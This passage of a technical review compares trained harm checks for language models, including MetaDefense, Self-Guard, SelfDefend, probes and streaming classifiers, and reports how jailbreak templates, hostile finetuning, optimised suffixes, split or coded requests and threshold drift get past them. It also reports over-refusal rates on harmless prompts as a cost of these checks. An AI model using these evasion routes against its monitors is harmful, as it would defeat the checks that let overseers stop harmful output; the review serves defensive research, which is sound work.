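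The reversed question gave the same results as the default in every cell, including the four accuracy figures that the table above leaves out. The paper concludes that order has a negligible effect. The reversal could have changed no verdicts, but eight identical figures could also come from a copying mistake, so this row is weak evidence that a trained check is insensitive to word order.

### Two other trained checks

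Two earlier projects also trained models to check for harm. *SELF-GUARD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained models to end each answer with a tag marking it as harmful or harmless. *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) first prompted a second copy of the model to check each query, then trained a small model to do the checking.

| | MetaDefense | Self-Guard | SelfDefend, tuned version |
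|---|---|---|---|
| Text judged | Query and unfinished answer | Finished answer | Query |
| Data | 10,000 query–answer pairs | 7,000 comments, then 894 question–answer pairs | 38,961 queries, 80% of them for training |
| Source of the verdicts | Group each pair came from | Toxicity scores, then group each pair came from | GPT-4 |
| Trained to write harmful answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model that runs the check | The answering model | The answering model | A separate Llama-2-7B |

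### Self-Guard: a tag at the end of the answer

In Self-Guard, a standing instruction tells the model to examine each answer and add the tag "harmful" or "harmless". Software removes a "harmless" tag and shows the answer, or replaces an answer tagged "harmful" with a fixed message. Judging takes only a few extra tokens, since the model does it in the same reply. (A later method with the same name, *Self-Guard* (2026), is unrelated. It steers the hidden states of reasoning models.)

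The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to tell harmful text from harmless text, using the 3,500 comments with the highest toxicity scores in a public dataset and 3,500 with a score of zero. A language model writes a reason for each comment's correct label, and the training text is that reason followed by the verdict. In the second stage, the model learns the habit of tagging from 447 harmful and 447 harmless question-and-answer pairs. GPT-3.5 supplied the harmful questions, and the researchers used a jailbreak to get harmful answers to them.

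Wang and colleagues tested Self-Guard on 200 harmful questions, asked plainly and with each of nine jailbreaks. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model Vicuna v1.5, the average attack success rate was 57.8% with no defence. An instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered it to 41.9%, and Self-Guard lowered it to 7.2%. Self-Guard's real figure is probably lower still, because most of the replies counted as failures were harmless and the model had correctly tagged them "harmless".

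The difference between 41.9% and 7.2% doesn't measure the gain over a prompt-only check, because the model was instructed to behave well, not to give a verdict. An experiment with the training stages comes closer to measuring that gain. After the first stage alone, the models never added a tag, even though they were instructed to. Because they gave no verdicts, this result doesn't show whether prompted verdicts would have been right. Software that asks a separate question and compares the probabilities of two words gets a verdict whether or not the model would have written one.

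The second stage alone brought Vicuna v1.5's rate down to 18.9%, so fewer than 900 examples produced most of the improvement. The first stage did not help LLaMA-2-Chat, which already had extensive safety training; its rate was 4.0% without that stage and 4.8% with it.

The labels also determined what the check would catch. On a broader set of forbidden requests, Self-Guard kept Vicuna v1.5's attack success rate to 1.2% for malware and 1.4% for illegal activity, but the rate was 68.8% for financial advice and 75.0% for health advice. OpenAI's usage policy restricted both subjects at the time, but requests for such advice can be polite, and the first training stage had taught the model about toxic comments. When Wang and colleagues added training examples from the missing subjects, the average attack success rate over all 13 categories fell from 28.9% to 10.0%.

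By contrast, the verdict words hardly mattered. In one test, the researchers trained a model to write "cat" for harmful answers and "dog" for harmless ones, to hide the tags from attackers who optimise a prompt to make the word "harmless" more probable. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the normal tags. This also suggests that a trained check depends little on its wording, and it is better evidence than the identical rows in the MetaDefense test.

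Self-Guard trains the model to answer every question in detail and relies on the tag for safety. This reduces needless refusals. LLaMA-2-Chat refused 34.5% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest before the training and 16.5% after it. But if the tag is wrong, nothing else stops a harmful answer, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. MetaDefense has a similar risk, though its training data contains refusals.

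### SelfDefend: learning the verdicts of GPT-4

SelfDefend checks the query while the main model is writing its answer. The software holds back the answer until the check returns "No", meaning it found no problem. Wang and colleagues wrote two versions of the check question. With the direct version, the model quotes any part of the request that breaks its safety rules. With the intent version, it summarises what the user really wants and then judges the summary.

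They first tested both versions of the question by prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without finetuning. They then had GPT-4 answer both versions for 38,961 opening messages from conversations in which people had tried to make a chatbot misbehave. They finetuned two copies of Llama-2-7B on GPT-4's answers, one for each version.

The table shows the share of attack prompts that each check missed, as a simple average over ten kinds of attack. Some attacks adapt to the model that writes the answers, so the prompts aimed at GPT-3.5 differ from those aimed at GPT-4.

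| Prompts aimed at | Model running the check | Direct question | Intent question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prompt only | 88% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B, trained | 25% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, prompt only | 7% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B, trained | 24% | 18% |

Each of these checks flagged between 0.4% and 3.2% of 805 ordinary prompts. Those prompts were not chosen to resemble harmful ones, so false positive rates on borderline queries could be much higher.

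The trained Llama model did far better than GPT-3.5 on the direct question, but it did not match GPT-4, whose verdicts it was trained on. GPT-4 was capable enough to miss only 7% with prompting alone. Changing the wording from the direct to the intent question changed the trained model's miss rate by about 5 points, compared with 56 for GPT-3.5. But Wang and colleagues did not report how an untrained Llama-2-7B answers either question, so we can't tell from the table how much training improved that model.

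Two kinds of attack account for much of the remaining gap between the trained model and GPT-4. The training messages were all in English, and with the direct question the trained model missed about 72% of harmful queries in Bengali, compared with 14% for GPT-4. It also missed 71% of prompts from an attack that splits a request into innocent-looking pieces, compared with 5% for GPT-4. The intent question cut the trained model's miss rate on these split requests to 18%, probably because a summary puts the pieces back together. Learning to copy GPT-4's verdicts did not give the trained model all of GPT-4's ability to understand disguised requests.

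Wang and colleagues also attacked the checks, using a program to optimise text to produce a "safe" verdict. The attack succeeded 99% of the time against the prompt-only question from LLM Self Defense, but only 8% and 9% of the time against the two trained models. Training alone can't explain the difference, because the attack succeeded every time against the original Llama Guard, which Meta had trained from the same Llama-2-7B. Llama Guard 2 likewise did worse on optimised suffixes than the general-purpose model it was trained from. Wang and colleagues attribute their models' resistance to a design that makes the model identify the harmful request before giving a verdict.

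A stronger attack put two pieces of optimised text in one prompt, one aimed at the check and the other at the answering model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. These attacks got through the whole system 32% of the time when the check used the direct question and 4% of the time when it used the intent question. To beat the intent question, the optimised text had to make the model doing the check summarise the harmful request accurately and still answer "No", which is probably harder than making it answer "No" straight away.

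The tuned version of SelfDefend is a guard model, since it has its own weights and only classifies queries. It needs extra memory, but a customer who finetunes the answering model can't alter it. If the check fails, the answering model still has whatever refusal training it received. MetaDefense and Self-Guard avoid the extra memory by putting the check in the answering model's own weights, which a customer's finetuning can change.

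## How a trained check holds up across templates and hostile finetuning

A trained check such as MetaDefense could fail because its training didn't include the template used in an attack, or because the customer's finetuning damaged it. Jiang and Pan test for both problems at once. They train the check only on harmful queries with no template, and the customer then finetunes and attacks the model using a chosen template.

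### Results by template

The table gives MetaDefense's attack success rates, averaged over the customer's three possible ordinary tasks (film reviews, news and mathematics).

| Model | Direct (seen) | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1.0% | 1.7% | **7.2%** | 4.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.5% | **11.1%** |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1% | **9.1%** | 1.5% | 4.3% |

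The most successful template, in bold, differs between models, but for each model it was the same whichever ordinary task the customer chose. For example, refusal suppression was also the most successful against Qwen, at 8.7%, when the task was school chemistry questions. The differences between templates are therefore unlikely to be chance variation between customers' finetuning runs. They could still be due to chance in the check training, because Jiang and Pan ran each experiment once and report no error bars. A developer who trains a check on a new model can't predict from these results which template will work best against it, and would have to test the templates on that model.

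The averages also hide some higher rates. The highest was 14.4%, for prefix injection against LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct after finetuning on film reviews.

Other defences did much worse on unseen templates. Booster is safety training designed to make later training on harmful data less effective. Jiang and Pan combined Booster with Llama Guard, which checked queries and responses. The next table shows attack success rates averaged over the three unseen templates.

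| Defence | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 65.8% | 42.1% | 54.8% |
| Booster with Llama Guard | 26.3% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| Trained check (MetaDefense) | 4.3% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Separate classifier | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

On LLaMA-2-7B, refusal training halved the success rate of direct attacks, from 78.8% to 38.8%, but barely lowered that of prefix injection, from 82.0% to 78.2%. Booster alone cut the success rate of direct attacks to 3.5% but left that of prefix injection at 63.6%. Adding Llama Guard lowered the prefix injection rate to 22.2%.

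The comparison with Llama Guard gives the trained check two advantages. Jiang and Pan cite the original Llama Guard from 2023, and newer guard models might do better. They also appear to have drawn the check's training queries and the test queries from the same collection, though no query was in both sets.

The separate classifier, which Jiang and Pan built from a second language model, beat the trained check on each model's weakest template. Attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with the classifier and 7.2% with the trained check on LLaMA-2-7B, 0.4% and 11.1% on Qwen, and 0.1% and 9.1% on LLaMA-3.2. So these disguised queries can be detected. The classifier's main advantage may be that the customer can't finetune it. It may also help that the classifier is used only for detection, while MetaDefense uses the same weights to write answers. Testing the trained check before the customer's finetuning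 would separate these explanations, but Jiang and Pan don't report such a test.

Check training somewhat reduced the model's general ability, though less than ordinary refusal training did. In the direct-attack experiments, Qwen solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems after check training, compared with 52.0% after refusal training and 64.7% without any safety training.

### Missed queries and false alarms

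For LLaMA-2-7B, Jiang and Pan also report how often the query check missed a harmful query.

| Template | After film reviews | After news | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.8% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Prefix injection | 1.3% | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| Role play | 7.9% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Refusal suppression | 5.1% | 3.3% | 5.5% |

Finetuning on mathematics did the most damage here, especially for prefix injection, but this doesn't hold for every model. On LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, prefix injection succeeded least often after finetuning on mathematics.

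When the query check missed a role-play query, little else stopped the attack. The check missed an average of 7.5% of role-play queries, and 7.2% of all role-play queries ended in a harmful answer.

The check rarely raised false alarms. It flagged no news articles or mathematics problems. It flagged 0.23% of film reviews in three of the four experiments and 1.38% in the role-play experiment. These percentages match 2 and 12 of the 872 sentences in the standard SST2 development set.

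Such low rates are weak evidence about how the check treats harmless queries that sound dangerous. As in Jiang and Pan's plots of hidden states, the harmless text looked nothing like harmful requests, and the customer had just finetuned the model on 900 harmless examples of the same kind. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes on the hidden states of chat models. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when the requests came from the same sources as the training data. On harmful requests from new sources and harmless ones written to look harmful, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.93, even before any finetuning. A trained check might lose accuracy in the same way.

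### Stress tests

Jiang and Pan then made the customer's attack harder to resist in several ways.

| Test | Model and template | Attack success without the trained check | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful samples in the upload | LLaMA-2-7B, prefix injection | 70.3% (refusal training) | 0.6% |
| 30% harmful samples | LLaMA-2-7B, prefix injection | 77.3% (refusal training) | 1.0% |
| 20 passes over the data | Qwen-2.5-3B, prefix injection | 41.4% (refusal training) | 2.0% |
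| 100 passes over the data | Qwen-2.5-3B, prefix injection | 74.3% (refusal training) | 2.4% |
| Text falsely labelled harmless | Qwen-2.5-3B, direct | not reported | 0.1–0.2% |
| Closed model | GPT-3.5 Turbo, prefix injection | 54.0% (no added defence) | 1.5% |

The trained check held up in every test, but some of the tests were easier than they look, because adding harmful samples to the uploaded finetuning data made the attack only slightly stronger. Prefix injection succeeded against the refusal-trained LLaMA-2-7B 70.3% of the time when the data contained no harmful samples, and raising the harmful share to 30% added only 7 percentage points.

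Longer finetuning was a harder test. It nearly doubled the attack's success against ordinary refusal training, but the trained check barely changed. However, the customer's learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was a fiftieth of the rate used to train the check, and Jiang and Pan report no test with larger updates.

A determined customer could also upload a much larger number of harmful samples than the MetaDefense tests used, which was at most 300. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tests other defences against 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and argues that a defence that resists finetuning early in an attack will resist less as training continues. It is unclear whether MetaDefense's trained check would weaken in the same way, because it only has to keep its verdict correct, while the other defences have to keep the model from giving harmful answers.

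In the labelling test, the attacker added text falsely labelling the query or response as harmless. Jiang and Pan call this an adaptive attack, but the attacker did not revise the labels after seeing the model's replies. The test also used the direct template, which succeeded against Qwen only 0.1% of the time without the labels. It shows that the model didn't simply believe the labels, but it doesn't show what happens when they are added to a harder template.

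The GPT-3.5 Turbo result is evidence that the method works beyond small open-weight models. OpenAI's released model gave harmful answers to 15.0% of the attacks before any further finetuning and 54.0% after hostile finetuning. When check training came before the hostile finetuning, the rate was 1.5%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.0% in both finetuned versions. The test used only prefix injection, which was not the most successful template against LLaMA-2-7B or Qwen. Testing all the templates would show whether another one works better against GPT-3.5 Turbo too.

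*Surgery* (2026), which proposes another defence against harmful finetuning, lists MetaDefense among existing defences, but the results above all come from Jiang and Pan's own experiments.

### Attacks outside the tests

None of the templates encodes or otherwise obscures the harmful request, though doing so can work much better than role play. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried five kinds of attack on seven open-weight models. A judge model rated 62.3% of the answers to obscured requests harmful or partly harmful, compared with 14.0% for role play.

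The MetaDefense tests also don't cover attacks spread over several messages or attacks that use optimised text, which SelfDefend's trained checks resisted only partly.

Jiang and Pan also don't test other languages. The finetuning data and the attack could both be in a language that the check training didn't cover. *TamperBench* (2026), a collection of stress tests for safety training, includes harmful finetuning in French and finetuning on jailbreak-style prompts.

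The query check is also vulnerable to an attacker who keeps rewording a query, because each new wording is another chance to get past it. Repeated attempts greatly weakened the defence that Bayoumi and colleagues tested. Resending identical text wouldn't help, because the check compares two probabilities that stay the same for the same text.

The most important omission from the tests may be finetuning data designed to change the check's verdict. The harmful samples in the tests train the model to answer harmful queries, and any damage to the check is a side effect. A customer who knew about the check could try to make it fail on purpose. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives some reason for concern, since it found that training against a fixed probe can move harmful text to the harmless side of the probe's boundary. A provider could make such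 an attack harder by screening uploads or by keeping the check in separate weights.

### How reliable the success rates are

Jiang and Pan used a single moderation model for scoring, taken from the BeaverTails project. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that moderation models detect harmful content, which is different from detecting whether an answer fulfills the request. An answer can be offensive without helping the attacker, or give dangerous help in neutral words.

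The choice of scoring method can greatly change the measured success rate of attacks. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 330 answers to disguised harmful requests, leaving out explicit refusals. People judged 73 of them, or 22%, to be successful attacks. When the same answers were scored with methods from earlier papers, one based on refusal keywords and Llama Guard counted none as successful, while another, from the benchmark JailbreakRadar, counted about 305, or 92%. The methods' accuracy ranged from 29% to 97%, with the paper's own method the most accurate.

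The same scoring method can give different results with different judge models. Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got an F1 score of 37.5%. Mu ran it on the same answers with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and got 85.0%. F1 combines the share of successful attacks a method finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are correct, and a perfect score is 100%.

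These 330 answers were deliberately hard to score. On a second set of 400 answers, which included refusals, the six methods Mu compared had F1 scores between 81.2% and 92.5%. The methods probably disagree less in ordinary tests, where many answers are plain refusals.

It can still be large enough to change which model looks safest. Niloy and Rahaman scored their 1,750 answers in three ways:

- a rule that looked for refusal phrases and very short answers gave an attack success rate of 27.0%;
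- a judge model gave 29.1% when partly harmful answers counted;
- the same judge model gave 2.6% when only fully harmful answers counted.

The first two totals are close, but the two methods give very different results for individual models. Llama-3.1-8B looked the most vulnerable under the rule, at 40.8%, but the second safest under the judge model, at 18.4%. This was partly because the rule recognised refusals with straight apostrophes but not curly ones, so it counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals as successful attacks. Niloy and Rahaman had not validated either method against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge model did.

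Hostile finetuning makes scoring harder, because a damaged model may stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a search for refusal phrases with Llama Guard's ratings on 91,090 outputs. The two disagreed on 9,653 (10.6%). In 92% of the disagreements, the search found no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated the output safe. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) found that harmful finetuning reduced refusals for every defence it tested, while a keyword-based harm score sometimes stayed the same or fell. It therefore reports a moderation score and the refusal rate together.

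MetaDefense's attack success rates on LLaMA-2-7B depend less on the moderation model than those of most other defences. Because flagged queries get no answer, the rate can't exceed the share of queries the check misses. That share was at most 8.0%, and measuring it requires labels only for the queries. The defences without a check have no such limit, and a stricter scoring method could lower their rates considerably. The trained check therefore almost certainly has an advantage, but the size of that advantage is less certain. Jiang and Pan don't report the query check's misses for the other two small models.

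### Does finetuning erase detection or shift it?

Later research on probes helps explain how a detector can fail after finetuning. Cao and colleagues trained probes on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to 138 versions of those models finetuned on harmless data. In 84 of these, the compliance rate on harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

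With their original thresholds, the probes that read the last token of the request still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. On requests from other sources, these probes were weaker even before finetuning, and afterward they separated harmful from harmless requests somewhat less well.

The probes that read the last token before the answer did much worse. In the versions where refusal had weakened, the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. Harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones almost every time, with an AUC of at least 0.981, but their scores had fallen, many of them below the threshold.

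Models also seem to keep much of their information about which requests are harmful after being finetuned on harmful data. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) finetuned three models on 300 harmful examples each, after which attacks succeeded 97% to 98% of the time. Probes trained on the finetuned models still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97. Because the researchers trained new probes for each model, this doesn't show that an existing detector would have kept working.

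In one of these models, the start of an answer was a poor predictor of whether the rest would be harmful. After finetuning on harmful cybersecurity data, the model assigned refusal a probability of at least 90% at the start of its answers to 32 requests, but it still produced harmful content for 22 of them.

Lee and colleagues tested existing detectors on six models finetuned on 100 harmful examples. They trained probes on the original models and applied them to the finetuned ones in 72 combinations of model, layer and training run. The probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones fairly well, with AUCs from 0.750 to 0.995, but classifying requests with the original threshold was at most 60% accurate in 49 of the 72 cases. Probes did almost as well on base models without safety training, which suggests that models learn most of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests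 before developers teach them to refuse.

A threshold can also drift the other way. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how probes performed after a developer updated the underlying model. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC hardly changed.

A self-check also has a threshold. MetaDefense blocks a query when the logit of "harmful" minus the logit of "harmless" is above zero. If finetuning lowers that difference on every query, the check will miss more harmful queries, even if it still ranks them above harmless ones. This may be why the untrained check on LLaMA-2-7B blocked so little.

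A provider could look for such a shift by running the check on stored harmless queries after each customer's finetuning, then adjust the threshold, but this may not be enough. When Lee and colleagues reset their probes' thresholds using only harmless prompts, accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%. A stored set of harmful queries would show directly how many the check now misses. These studies measured hidden states and didn't ask the models a check question, so we don't yet know how far verdicts shift.

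The provider could instead try to prevent the shift. SafeHold, a defence by Tian and colleagues, adds eight trusted safety prompts to the customer's finetuning to preserve the model's refusals. It lowered attack success by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended finetuning, and the models wrongly refused 2.73% of harmless XSTest prompts. A provider could add examples of the check question in the same way, so that the model continues to train on the check while it learns the customer's task. MetaDefense trains the model on the check only before the customer's finetuning.

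## Repeating the check during an answer, and what it costs

MetaDefense runs its query check once and its partial-response check repeatedly while the model writes. Jiang and Pan set out the procedure as a loop:

1. The model reads the user's query.
2. The software adds the check question about the query and compares the probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless" as the next word. If "harmful" is more probable, the user gets a refusal and the loop ends.
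3. Otherwise the software removes the question, and the model writes the next k tokens of its answer.
4. If the answer is now complete, the user gets it. If not, the software adds the check question about the response. After a "harmful" verdict, the answer stops there with a safety reminder. After a "harmless" verdict, the software works out a new k and returns to step 3.

Because of the order in step 4, the model never checks the end of an answer. An answer that finishes within the first k tokens gets no partial-response check. Asking the model one more question, about the finished answer, would cover both cases.

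The loop uses the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess all the text at each pause, which would be slow. At every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value, which later tokens use through the attention mechanism. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows, and the software can store them. To run a check, the model only has to process the dozen or so tokens of the check question, all in one pass. The software then deletes the question's keys and values, and the model continues the answer from the remaining ones.

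### How long to wait between checks

The number of tokens until the next check depends on the last verdict:

k = γ × P(harmless)

Here γ is a number that the developer chooses, and P(harmless) is the probability the model just gave to the word "harmless". A lower probability makes the next check come sooner. With γ = 32, the next check comes after about 29 tokens if the probability is 0.9, and after about 18 if it is 0.55.

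When "harmless" and "harmful" have nearly all the probability, the interval k stays between about γ/2 and γ, or 16 and 32 tokens. This is because the model only continues if "harmless" is more probable than "harmful", which puts P(harmless) between about 0.5 and 1. The interval is shorter only if other words have a large share of the probability. For example, with 0.2 for "harmless" and 0.1 for "harmful", k would be about 6.

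A smaller γ lowered the attack success rate and ended harmful answers sooner, but it slowed answers to mathematics problems. Jiang and Pan suggest a value between 16 and 64.

Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. A 1,000-token answer checked every 32 tokens is checked 31 times. If each check independently had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging harmless text, the checks would cut off about 3% of harmless answers of this length. The true figure would be lower, because successive checks read mostly the same text and tend to agree. Jiang and Pan report false positives only for the query check, but accuracy on their ordinary tasks hardly changed, so the partial-response check can't have stopped many correct answers.

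Repeated checks are less precise without training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues ran a prompt-only check at intervals while Gemma-2-9b-it answered harmless questions, and counted a false alarm if any check flagged the answer. The check flagged at most 0.6% of answers to mathematics and coding problems, 3.4% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 20.6% on XSTest's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

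### What the second check adds

Jiang and Pan tested each check alone on LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the customer's three possible tasks.

| | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query check alone | 1.4% | 3.2% | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Partial-response check alone | 25.1% | 10.4% | 32.8% | 26.6% |
| Both | 1.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% | 4.1% |

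The query check accounts for most of the drop in attack success. Adding the second check nearly halved the success rate of prefix injection but lowered the other rates by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Those smaller differences could be due to chance, since the experiments were run only once.

The partial-response check did much worse alone, but it still stopped most attacks, whereas 78% to 82% succeeded with no defence. One likely reason for the weaker result is that the user keeps the text the model writes before the first check. If that text is already harmful, the attack can count as a success even when the check then works. Prefix injection was the least successful attack against this check, possibly because it makes the model open with agreement, which uses up tokens before any harmful content appears.

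The two checks also seem to miss the same attacks. Used alone, the partial-response check stopped more than half of the role-play attacks that would otherwise have worked, but it stopped only about 1 in 25 of those that got past the query check. The same model does both checks with the query in its context, so wording that causes a wrong verdict at the first check probably causes one at the second.

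When the second check finds harmful text, the service can't take back what the user has already seen. A service can avoid this by holding back each stretch of the answer until it has been checked. *SentGuard* (2026) does this with a buffer, using a guard model that judges answers sentence by sentence. The user then sees the answer in small batches, each slightly delayed.

### Time and memory

Jiang and Pan timed harmful queries that used refusal suppression, along with ordinary mathematics problems.

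| Defence | Memory | Seconds per harmful query | Seconds per mathematics problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 26.3 GB | 4.77 | 3.62 |
| Trained check (MetaDefense) | 26.3 GB | 0.56 | 3.67 |
| Booster with Llama Guard | 52.6 GB | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Separate classifier | 52.6 GB | 0.08 | 3.52 |

The trained check is fast on harmful queries because it blocks early, but the mathematics column matters more for a service where nearly all queries are harmless. In that column, the check added 0.05 seconds, or about 1%, compared with ordinary refusal training.

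The trained check's clearest advantage is that it needs half as much memory as either system with a second model. The separate classifier was faster, rejecting harmful queries in a seventh of the time. Part of that difference probably comes from the few harmful queries that the trained check misses, because the model then spends several seconds writing a response to each.

### Rewinding instead of stopping

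Software can also respond to a bad verdict by going back and trying different words. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, did this with a prompt-only check. The model proposes several short continuations of its answer. The software follows one of them and asks the model whether the text so far is harmful, scoring "harmless" as +1 and "harmful" as −1. It asks twice with the two options swapped and averages the scores, which cancels any preference for the first or second option. Then it rewinds and picks the continuation with the highest value of

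v + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

where v is the continuation's average score so far, p is the probability the model gave it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all the candidates, and c is a constant. The first term favours continuations that have scored well, and the second favours probable ones that the search has barely explored. After several rounds, the continuation with the most tries becomes part of the answer, and the search moves on.

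Repeating the check during an answer raised the base model LLaMA 30B's share of harmless answers from 82% to 97%, but generation took more than four times as long. Having the model write up to 500 answers and choose one was far slower and reached only 88%.

RAIN's gains depend on how well the model judges its own text. Measured against GPT-4's labels, self-evaluation by the base LLaMA-2 models was 52% accurate at 7 billion parameters, 61% at 13 billion and 98% at 70 billion. The 7-billion result is hardly better than guessing, which fits Jiang and Pan's finding that LLaMA-2-7B blocked few attacks without training to check for harm. Against optimised suffixes, RAIN cut the attack success rate from 86% to 72% for Vicuna-7B and from 94% to 19% for Vicuna-33B. The suffixes did not target the self-evaluation, and Li and colleagues do not claim that RAIN resists attacks that do.

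In backtracking, which did poorly on unseen templates in Jiang and Pan's tests, the model decides when to rewind and signals it by writing a reset token. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) had the software discard everything before that token. Unlike Jiang and Pan, they left the unsafe text out of the training loss, so the model learns to abandon such text without learning to write it.

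After supervised finetuning alone, Llama-3-8B reset in only 0.2% of its answers to unsafe prompts, so this stage had little effect. After a second stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, it reset in 49.9%. Unsafe answers fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained in the same two stages without a reset token. Since so few answers would have been unsafe without the token, most of the resets were unnecessary. On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system's useful output fell by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less probable removed most of the delay and lost output, with little loss of safety. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

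The method also helped against attacks on Llama-3-8B:

| Attack | Without backtracking | With backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of a harmful answer | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Suffix also optimised to prevent a reset | 73.0% | 21.0% |

The model recovered best when the attacker had written the harmful opening directly, which closely matches its training. It did worst against AutoDAN's long prompts, which are unlike anything in the training data.

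A reset can come late in an answer, so a service that displays text immediately has to erase what the user has been reading. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that discarding several pages over one bad sentence is also wasteful. Its method goes back only as far as the problem and replaces the faulty part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) shortens the procedure further by having the model output the type of violation and how far to go back.

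### Guards and probes that read along

Older guard models classify finished answers, but newer ones can check an answer as it is generated. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), first classifies the prompt and then labels every token of the answer as safe, unsafe or controversial.

Anthropic's first system of this type, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the output as the model wrote it. The output classifier could not see the request, so attackers got past it by having the model answer in coded language that looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced both with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the query. People paid to attack the systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities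 in 695,000 attempts on the old one and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. The new system's rate was about half the old one's, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

This result complicates the case for judging an answer in isolation, because hiding the query also hides what a coded answer means.

The combined classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues added a probe, which needs almost no extra computation because it reads hidden states that the main model has already computed. In the final system, the probe monitors every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier finetuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then weighs the two scores about equally. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system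 used about a fortieth of the computation that the combined classifier needs alone. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show how the system would handle other kinds of harm.

The probe and the classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Their scores also agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests they make different mistakes. MetaDefense's two checks put almost the same question to the same model, and the second added much less.

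Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar two-step design, which uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest to a language model. Using the language model for 8% of inputs gave a lower error rate than using it for all of them, although the error bars were wide. These probes read only the user's input and did little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Probes trained on short texts also tended to fail on long ones. OpenAI uses activation classifiers, another name for such probes, to monitor its own models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

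*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on probes that score every token. The team, at Reflection AI, trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on the hidden states of the company's Beam model. They divided long agent sessions into chunks, each holding one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model prompted to judge the text, caught 72.7%. Unlike Kimi K3, the probe was trained on over a million of these labelled chunks, so its higher score reflects specialised training as well as access to hidden states.

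In 1,865 of 2,828 harmful sessions, the probe raised its first alert before or during the first harmful chunk. In 795 sessions the first alert came after that chunk, and in the other 168 there was no alert.

Running the probe on its own GPU reduced the model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Running it on the model's GPUs reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Both setups held back each token until the probe had scored it. A service can avoid this wait by running the probe in the background, but *Undercurrent* (2026), a software tool for running probes, notes that a probe must run in step with the model to stop an answer.

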